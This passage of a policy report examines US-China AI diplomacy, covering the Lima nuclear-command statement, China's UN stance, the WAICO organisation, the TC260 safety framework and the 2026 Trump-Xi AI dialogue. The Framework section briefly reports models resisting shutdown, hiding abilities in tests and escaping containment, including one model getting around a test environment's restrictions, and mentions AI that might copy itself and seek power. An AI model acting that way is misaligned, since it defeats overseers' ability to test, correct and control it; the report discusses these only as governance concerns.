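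The statement does not restrict conventional weapons either, even those that could affect nuclear ones. For example, an autonomous underwater drone armed with an ordinary torpedo might sink a submarine carrying nuclear missiles. No machine would have decided to use a nuclear weapon, but the country that lost the submarine might well consider using one. The Lima readouts cover such a drone only in their language about being prudent and responsible, and the two governments did not return to military AI until a pledge in 2026. The statement also provides no way to check compliance, which would be a problem even if its scope were wider.

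### How much the agreement proves

Sullivan told The Times that the statement was "a breaking of the seal", and he argues in his essay that it showed the two leading AI powers could manage risks together while competing hard. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) called it a big victory for Biden after months of reported resistance. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, was more restrained, but identified the nuclear sentence as the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise resembled the one from Woodside.

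The opposing view is that the two governments announced something neither intended to change. Among the think-tank experts, Zheng Lefeng, MacCarthy and Schonander lean toward this view, and Sullivan's remarks in Lima partly support them. He said he saw no imminent risk and was "not saying someone was imminently going to hand over" nuclear weapons to AI. He described a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in this field.

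Sullivan answers that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". The length of the negotiation partly supports him. Beijing took more than a year to accept a sentence that required no military concession, so accepting it must have been politically difficult, probably because it could strain relations with Moscow and because China would be seen to adopt an American proposal. China's willingness to accept it anyway is useful evidence about what its leaders will do for a working relationship with Washington. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would accept a limit on a weapon or a model they wanted to build, and the same is true of the Americans.

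The agreement is also weak evidence that the Geneva format works. The two governments were negotiating the sentence before the delegations met, and neither Geneva readout mentions nuclear weapons. The delegates may have helped by finding that both sides feared an accidental nuclear war, but national leaders and their closest advisers were probably mainly responsible for the agreement.

When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, he said, "No, obviously not." According to two industry sources quoted by The Times in May 2026, people in AI companies were advising the Trump administration to seek deals with Beijing on specific risks, like the one on nuclear command, instead of a single sweeping agreement. Most of the risks they had in mind would be harder to handle this way. The Lima statement called for both governments to continue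 what they were already doing, whereas a deal on cyberattacks or biological weapons would probably require AI companies in both countries to change how they test and release their models.

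## The United Nations and China's own governance proposals

At the Geneva talks of May 2024, China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules on AI. In September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun again backed a leading role for the UN, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). But China has also published several proposals of its own, and in July 2026 it set up an international AI organisation in Shanghai that is not part of the UN.

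### Why Beijing prefers the United Nations

China has a seat at the UN, as do all 193 member states, but it belongs to neither the G7 nor the network of AI safety institutes and has no say in the standards they set. In September 2026, after the heads of three American companies called for slower frontier AI development, China Daily compared their plan to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" (CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*).

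Most UN members are developing countries without a frontier AI developer. Many of them worry more about a shortage of computers and trained people than about losing control of AI. Before the UN's first dialogue on AI governance in 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China's emphasis on access therefore matches what many governments want, though Beijing may also benefit from it in other ways.

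A government that prefers to discuss AI at the UN also need not expect limits on its own laboratories any time soon. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, concludes that none of the UN's current initiatives can produce binding regulation and that nobody there is discussing a treaty.

### The texts of 2023 and 2024

The Security Council held its first debate on AI on 18 July 2023, with Britain in the chair. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, compared unregulated AI to a "runaway wild horse" and made the remark about a "stop button". He also asked for warning and response mechanisms and for testing throughout a system's life. Zeng Yi, who later signed the Ditchley statement, told the Council that AI might cause human extinction (MIRI). Both men raised loss of control at the UN more than three months before the Bletchley summit.

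Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative that October. Several of its short list of principles concern safety: AI should always remain under human control, testing should depend on the level of risk, and countries should work together against misuse by terrorists and criminals. The Initiative also supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. Much of the rest supports equal rights to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers. The Initiative sets no limit on what models can do and places no obligation on developers that an outsider could check.

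In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI, both without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors. China led the second, in July, on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity, and the United States co-sponsored it. The second came seven weeks after the unproductive day of talks in Geneva, so the two governments could support each other's texts even when relations on AI were poor. The overlap in subject helped, since the American resolution also called for closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Neither resolution treats loss of control as a danger in its own right.

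### The Action Plan of July 2025

China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its 13 proposals contain more on safety than the earlier Chinese texts:

- shared platforms for safety tests whose results countries would mutually recognise
- a global framework for exchanging information about threats
- more research on making models interpretable, so that people can understand how they reach their outputs
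- systems for tracing misuse
- technical safety guidelines for open-source communities

Mutual recognition of tests would be a big step, because a British or American institute would have to trust a Chinese laboratory's results, or the reverse, and each would need to know how the other had run its tests. The Action Plan does not explain how countries would achieve this. Concordia AI points out that the plan appeared under the conference's name instead of coming directly from the central government, and that no agency is publicly responsible for carrying it out. The Foreign Ministry did put the text on its website, so the plan has some official standing.

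### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI organisation at the same conference. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the first signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August, Wang was speaking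 of 38 founders.

No member of the G7 or the EU has joined. In the BRICS group of emerging economies, seven of the eleven members signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not, according to *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The intelligent majority", 2026), which the Russian specialist Anna Sytnik wrote for the newspaper Kommersant.

The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature gave the first in November 2026 (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)), and the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted the agreement. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, says both the agreement and the Russian decree take effect on 26 November. Unless a third country had ratified the agreement by then, only the decree can have taken effect.

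WAICO's rules give China no special power. Each member has one vote in the Council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. If all 38 founders were members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 votes would be enough to pass a decision at a meeting of that size. With only the first three members, two would make a quorum, so Magliveras fears that WAICO could begin as little more than a bilateral arrangement.

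China's influence is more likely to come from money and staff. Besides members' contributions, the Council may accept funds from companies, individuals and governments. Sytnik notes that the agreement does not cap a single donor's share or require a public register of donations. The agreement also does not provide for a permanent, independent body of technical experts, though WAICO is supposed to help align technical standards.

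Frontier risk is a small part of the agreement. One of its four purposes is to jointly address the risks of AI and promote safe and trustworthy systems. Most of its functions concern development, such as matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, and building an open-source ecosystem. It covers only civilian AI. None of the functions Magliveras lists includes testing frontier models or investigating accidents.

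Beijing presents WAICO as a supplement to the UN, and one of its functions is to promote convergence with the UN's work. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. But Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) describes it as operating outside the UN system, which is in tension with China's wish for the UN to lead. Sytnik's explanation is that the UN can offer all states a forum for principles but does not provide chips, cloud computing or rights to models. Alongside WAICO, Beijing has promised developing countries 5,000 training places, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 of them.

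### Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework, a technical document, contains China's most detailed official thinking about frontier risk. TC260, the standards committee behind the *anquan* requirements for chatbots, publishes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework is not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment thinks it may preview Chinese technical standards and possibly regulations.

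The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 9 September 2024 (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*). It said one could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. The second version, a year later, added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" one of the governing principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival (The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). The second version also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance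 Framework 2.0*).

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), no longer treats the danger as purely a future one. The preface describes AI as already showing a self-accelerating tendency to improve itself, and raises the possibility that its speed and direction might exceed human control. According to MIRI, the text also covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities in tests or broke out of containment. A long appendix covers the risks of AI agents. The drafters also had a Chinese case to consider, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which got around the restrictions of a British test environment in August 2026.

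The Framework is much closer to the concerns of the scientists' dialogues than the Initiative or the WAICO agreement is. This is partly because TC260 writes for people who build and regulate AI, while the diplomatic texts have to attract governments that mostly use it. But promoting innovation is the first priority even in the Framework. Other state experts are less worried. A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*).

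Xi has since used the Framework's wording himself. At the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, he asked countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for early-warning and emergency systems. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI, but she is unsure that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. The day before, an essay in the Party's main theory journal had used a wider idea of human control that included preserving human judgement. "Controllable" (可控) can also refer to political control or a preference for domestic technology, so it raises some of the same translation problems as *anquan*.

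### The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 the General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. Resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, settled how both would work. China's Action Plan had called for an early start to both.

In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two years earlier the United States had led the Assembly's first resolution on AI, so most of the change in this forum came from the American side.

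Yoshua Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. In its first report, published in July 2026, the panel estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. It also found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel's report makes no policy recommendations. The co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise the evidence.

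The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Later that week, at an ITU summit in Geneva, the Chinese think tank CAICT invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. This was closer to practical safety work than most of what governments discussed at the Dialogue.

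At a forum co-organised by Brookings, some participants saw the Dialogue's meeting as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape global AI governance, while others found it abstract. The panel has a three-year term, but the Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, unless the Assembly extends it.

### Military AI

The two main sets of talks on military AI outside the UN are both Western in origin. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States launched its own Political Declaration, in which governments promise measures such as legal reviews of weapons, operator training and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 countries have endorsed the voluntary declaration, but China has not.

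| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Did not endorse | Led |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Abstained | In favour |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2024 | In favour | In favour |
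| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Seoul Blueprint, which the reporter in Lima asked Jake Sullivan about, called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover early warning and software that advises a leader, which the Lima statement leaves out. Washington had used the same phrase in the first version of its Political Declaration but dropped it in the revised version of November 2023. Beijing refused the broad wording in Seoul, then accepted the narrower Lima wording two months later. The Lima text was less purely American than it looked, because its phrase about developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible" way is close to the language of China's own Initiative of 2023.

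Talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They work by consensus, so any participating state can block a result. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" systems, which it described as ones that are lethal, act without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, an autonomous drone with a working off switch would be allowed. Few armies would want a weapon that fits the whole description, so such a ban would do little to restrict China.

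China's abstention in 2023 also shows that it does not automatically support UN texts. In September 2026, its deputy UN ambassador, Sun Lei, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously and avoid an arms race, according to The Straits Times. This position is consistent with the Initiative and about as general.

### A serious proponent or a bid for influence

Several specialists think China's concern about frontier risk is growing. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina, notes that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their speeches, whereas Xi featured it prominently in July 2026. She suggests that Beijing saw the safety of the underlying models as a remote problem while Chinese models lagged, and takes it more seriously now that they are approaching the frontier. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition"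 among countries. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules for Chinese developers. Such rules would be better evidence of concern than speeches, because they would burden Chinese companies.

The sceptics look mainly at what China offers poorer countries. Schaefer herself calls WAICO a bid to compete with Washington and a way to move developing countries onto Chinese AI technology. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), as its title suggests, also treats the conference as a bid for leadership. The Business Times opinion article *Waico* argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. A ministry that trains its staff on Chinese models and adopts Chinese standards will find it expensive to switch later. Johanna Costigan, also at DigiChina,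 doubts that Beijing would put its promises of diversity and equality ahead of its political preferences. She cannot imagine it supporting Taiwan's work on its own language model, for example.

These views are compatible, since a government can fear losing control of AI and also want customers and votes. China's offers on access specify numbers and recipients, but its international proposals on frontier risk contain no thresholds or deadlines. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies (CNA). It relies on duties for developers, state standards and outside testing, all under its own regulators. The case that China takes frontier risk seriously therefore depends more on the Framework and what regulators do with it than on WAICO. But the Framework is also meant for foreign readers, since TC260 publishes it with a full English translation.

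The United States is competing for the same countries. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI, had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. Kazakhstan joined it in June and became a founder of WAICO in July. According to Sytnik, American officials have drafted a warning that countries that also join the rival Chinese system could be expelled from Pax Silica. A government that belongs to both and has to choose between them could lose either American chips or Chinese models and training.

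## The US-China talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing began talking about AI again while they competed for partners in the developing world. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. The meetings produced a government dialogue, a promise of an incident channel (an agreed line for warning the other government of a serious AI accident or attack) and an understanding on military AI that is known mainly from one American official's account. Officials held only one session that both governments clearly counted as part of the dialogue, in New York on 20 September.

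### The agreement in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, two years after the Geneva talks. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, but he gave no agenda or date. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, according to Geopolitechs, so the American account of it came from television interviews.

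Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would discuss "guardrails", including the protocol on non-state actors. Trump was less sure on Fox News. Asked whether there would be guardrails, he answered "That could be", then said they were hard to agree on with a competitor, and then said he wanted some. Chinese officials who watched both interviews would have had trouble telling how much the administration wanted beyond cooperation against criminals and terrorists.

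Bessent nevertheless counted the planned AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements, and said they could start "within the next four to eight weeks". AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* noted that Beijing had not confirmed this timetable. The first meeting would have fallen between mid-June and mid-July, but the New York session came eighteen weeks after the summit. The reason for the delay is unclear, but the presidents had left open who would attend and what they would discuss, and settling this may have taken the summer.

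### Why the talks resumed

MacCarthy and Schonander see Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos as the turning point, and Bessent's remarks support this view. Just before describing the talks with China to CNBC, Bessent said Mythos had been a "step function jump" in ability and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, also cited Mythos in an essay published during the visit.

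But some prominent Chinese experts had wanted talks before the model was known outside Anthropic. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue, and at the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Washington was still lukewarm about talks, and its dealings with Beijing over AI had centred on chips and computing power. The main change in the spring was in the American position.

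The planned presidential meetings also helped, because presidents who meet several times in a year need results to announce, and a dialogue is easy to agree to. In their May interviews, Trump and Bessent both stressed that the United States was well ahead in AI, which probably made the talks easier to defend at home. An administration that believes it is winning can present talks with its rival as prudent, but it also has less reason to offer much in them.

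### What Chinese experts proposed

Several Chinese scholars published their own ideas for an agenda in the days around Trump's visit. They do not speak for the government, but their ideas were much more specific than the official announcement.

Xiao Qian of CISS, writing on 12 May, objected to the idea of an "AI race", which in her view increases mistrust and gives developers the wrong incentives on safety. She thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposed four narrower steps:

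- technical exchanges on how to evaluate the safety of AI systems
- exercises in which the two countries, together or in parallel, work through an AI emergency
- talks on terminology and on ways of classifying risks
- a means of communicating about AI incidents

Each of these could go ahead without the others, and none would require either country to stop building anything.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. He suggested asking other nuclear powers to adopt it, working out detailed controls for nuclear command, and taking the principle to the United Nations. His long list of civilian subjects included loss of control over AI agents, misuse by terrorists, deepfakes, employment, climate change, public health and legal questions. A dialogue covering all of these would have little time for each, though the easier subjects might keep officials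 meeting when talks on the harder ones stalled.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai argued that the harder the United States and China each seek security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become, unless they share some guardrails. She set three conditions for cooperation.

Cai's first condition was reciprocity. Both sides would exchange information on safety incidents, evaluation methods, red-teaming and deepfake detection, but China would not let itself be "folded passively into" reviews or compliance rules that the United States had designed alone. Her second condition was that the talks cover only serious dangers, such as cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and AI in nuclear command. Cai worried that governments would otherwise use AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange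 and the movement of researchers. Her third condition was openness to developing countries, so that AI governance would not be limited to a few powers.

Cai's condition of reciprocity would be the hardest for an American negotiator to meet. The United States has the stronger models, so China might learn more than the United States from an equal exchange of test methods or incident reports. Cai's second condition is partly a complaint about American technology policy. But in the newsletter's summaries, neither she nor the two CISS scholars made lifting chip controls a condition for talking about safety, whereas some participants say the Chinese delegation did in Geneva.

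### New York and the role of the Treasury

The first session took place on Sunday 20 September, during trade talks in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation. Bessent led the Americans, with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. Xinhua's report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), devotes only its last sentence to AI, gives no details of the discussion, and names nobody from a technical agency. The readouts after Geneva were much more detailed.

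Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the session as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This was the mechanism's eighth round. Neither government appears to have explained why the Treasury leads on the American side, but the ministry's statement is the best available clue. Bessent and He already ran a channel that met regularly and reported to the two presidents, and adding AI to its agenda was simpler than rebuilding the 2024 arrangement.

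The change had an advantage on the Chinese side, because a vice premier has a much better chance of getting the agencies in charge of AI to act than the Foreign Ministry official who led the delegation in Geneva. Bessent had already been dealing with the leading American AI companies, which he described in May as "very good partners" of the government.

The main disadvantage of a trade channel is that trade negotiators have other priorities and are not experts on AI models. It is also harder to keep out the dispute over technology restrictions that spoiled the Geneva talks when the same two officials negotiate about tariffs and investment. Combining these subjects might eventually allow a trade-off between safety and market access, but a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could also stop the safety talks.

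Bessent is also not an obvious person to offer Beijing relief. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes him as more hawkish on China than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has favoured selling it American chips.

### The September texts

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House published a fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua reported the Chinese version the next day in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The table compares the two versions, using the account of the American text in Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

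| Point | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To meet on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI-related incidents" |
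| Terminology | Both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

The two governments agreed on almost everything except what to call the subject. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people. In the researchers' sense, no "SI incident" has happened yet, while a faulty program in a power station could count as an "AI-related incident". The Trump administration almost certainly means the broader category. Still, the two countries opened a dialogue under two names, although Xiao had suggested that they begin by comparing their terms.

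The American and Chinese texts differ only slightly on the date. A meeting in October would have fit the American text but been too early for the Chinese one. On 10 November Bessent still described the dialogue's work as yet to come, so in practice both sides were aiming for November.

Both versions also refer to the "next" meeting of the dialogue, although the presidents were only then establishing it, so the two governments evidently counted New York as the first round. They had already announced the same dialogue in May. The September agreement added a date, an American name and the incident channel, which Bessent had focused on in talks the previous weekend. That summer's AI accidents probably made such a channel easier to justify, though Berkowitz points out that neither government had explained which incidents would call for its use.

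The purpose of the talks had broadened since May. Bessent had then described talks aimed at keeping models away from non-state actors, but neither version of the September agreement mentions such actors. The phrase "risks and benefits" could cover nearly any subject on Sun's list. That breadth made the agreement easier for Beijing to accept but gave the delegations little guidance on what to do first.

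CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts it cited saw no major breakthrough at the summit but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

### What each side wanted by November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, at a dinner in New York for the National Committee on US-China Relations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carries a Reuters report of the speech. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping the technology subject to human judgement. He warned that neither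 side should have illusions about their differences.

This was much closer to what Xiao and Cai had proposed than to Bessent's own description in May. Both scholars had asked for exchanges on evaluation methods and for communication about incidents. They may not have influenced him, since people in the unofficial dialogues had discussed such measures for years. But Chinese experts and the American negotiator had some of the same items on their lists before the next round.

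Exchanging test methods would not oblige anyone to use them. In a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That negotiation would be much harder, because it would mean rules for companies instead of a conversation among officials.

China's official aims are less clear. Before the May summit, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for a "race to the top" on safety and said one should check the brakes before setting off, which suggests China wants to discuss more than non-state actors. Xi has emphasized keeping AI under human control. Xie also spoke at the November dinner, but ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) ("Bessent: US to focus on 'super intelligence' in consultations with China during Shenzhen APEC") reports only general remarks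 about cooperation.

Beijing also wants fewer restrictions on technology. Two days after Bessent's speech, China Daily accused Washington in an editorial of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while limiting high-tech exports to China. Beijing had made much the same complaint in Geneva. The newspaper called for the two countries to put cooperation first and keep competition within limits.

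This time, however, the complaint did not stop the talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington tightened its chip rules again. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still received Trump warmly and promised closer cooperation on AI. One explanation is that Chinese leaders now take the dangers more seriously than in 2024, as Sullivan believes. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, offers another in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. She thinks Beijing needs to stop the escalation of export controls and sees Trump as its best hope. If she is right, the AI talks are useful to China partly because they please him. Both explanations could be true, and nothing that happened in Shenzhen helps to show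 which matters more.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The Chinese and American accounts of what the two leaders agreed about AI differ greatly.

Global Times (2026), citing Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. The report does not mention military AI. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 already contained the principle of human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Foreign Ministry's account also says Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no specific safety mechanism.

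The account of the military understanding comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the day after the meeting. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, quotes him giving two versions of what the presidents agreed: that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

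The first version would cover far more than the second. Many warships carry automatic guns that can shoot down an incoming missile faster than a sailor could approve the shot. Taken literally, the first version would forbid such a gun if it used AI to choose its own targets, and neither navy is likely to have agreed to that so quickly. The second version would allow the gun, but it would also allow a general to approve an attack in the morning and leave software to choose the targets for the rest of the day, because a human was involved in the launch. Bessent did not say what makes an operation "major".

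"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which the two governments used in Lima, because a person who approves whatever the machine recommends is still involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, raised this problem in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He said China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy, and that without clear limits commanders under pressure could come to depend on its advice. He also said experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. The simulations in the unofficial dialogues could help provide them.

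The Shenzhen understanding nominally goes further than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But both governments published the Lima wording, whereas VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the Shenzhen understanding. Shortly after the meeting, Bloomberg noted that Washington had not yet published its own account.

Bessent took part in the meeting, so his report deserves some weight. Xi's words about human control are broad enough to include weapons, but also chatbots. Until Beijing confirms the military part, it is safest to say that the presidents agreed to it according to an American participant. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

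Trump's other statements about AI that week are hard to reconcile. At the APEC summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he added that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. Back at the White House on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". In May he had called guardrails between competitors difficult, and in September he was still reluctant to add any. WGCU did not report what the new guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. It did report that technology outages in the United States had put Trump under pressure and led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

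The two statements are compatible if Trump objects to global rules but not to a private arrangement with Xi. Such an arrangement would be the kind of closed club Cai warned against, and it would be hard to reconcile with China's insistence on working through the United Nations. But Beijing has accepted bilateral arrangements with Washington before, and it could describe this one as a supplement to the UN's work, much as it describes WAICO.

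Bessent insisted that competition between the countries would not affect the military understanding. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. By November he was describing China's models as part of the problem, whoever was using them, whereas in May the shared threat had been non-state actors with powerful models.

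### The round due in November and the G20 in Miami

It is unclear whether the round due in November took place. A caption in Abiri's commentary of 24 November still described it as due that month. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the date as 27 November and were preparing the agenda and the list of participants through the trade mechanism, but it named no source. Its account of the New York session also follows the September announcement so closely that it may contain no independent information. The 27th was the day after Thanksgiving, an awkward but possible date for an American delegation.

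Neither government appears to have published a readout of an AI meeting on or around that date. The delegations may still have met, since even the New York session had received only a sentence. But China's commerce ministry did publicise other talks that week, reporting on 25 November that officials had met in Beijing on the two previous days to discuss farm trade, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

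Those farm talks took place under the Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi had also agreed to create in May. By late November the board's working group on agriculture had met for two days, and a summary of its subjects had been published. The AI dialogue came out of the same summit but had produced much less public output. Some of that difference is understandable, because tariffs and farm exports are familiar subjects with established officials. But the difference still suggests that AI was not the most urgent business in the channel that Bessent and He were running.

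Trump and Xi were expected to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government seems to have announced an AI agenda for that meeting. The presidents could help the military understanding most by both publishing it in the same words, as Biden and Xi came close to doing in Lima. They may be busier with trade, because their truce runs only until 10 January. A new Congress takes office that month, and Bloomberg reported that Democrats were signalling they would press the administration for stricter controls on advanced chips.

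## Hotlines and incident agreements as models for an AI incident channel

By November 2026 Washington and Beijing had agreed to create an AI incident channel but had not finished building it. Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the two governments were still establishing the line, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Earlier emergency lines between rival governments give a fair idea of what makes a government answer. The United States and the Soviet Union used theirs in several crises. The United States and China copied some of these lines, with much poorer results.

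### The lines between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) retells the Soviet ambassador's story of handing telegrams to a messenger and hoping he would go straight to the telegraph office. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. It used teleprinters because written text is harder to misunderstand than speech and gives leaders time to think. Operators at both ends tested it every hour, so they would have noticed a fault before a crisis.

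The link proved useful in the Six-Day War of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake, and American carrier aircraft took off to help. Washington used the link to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet leaders would not think the United States was entering the war. An AI channel would have much the same purpose, letting one government explain an alarming event before the other has to guess.

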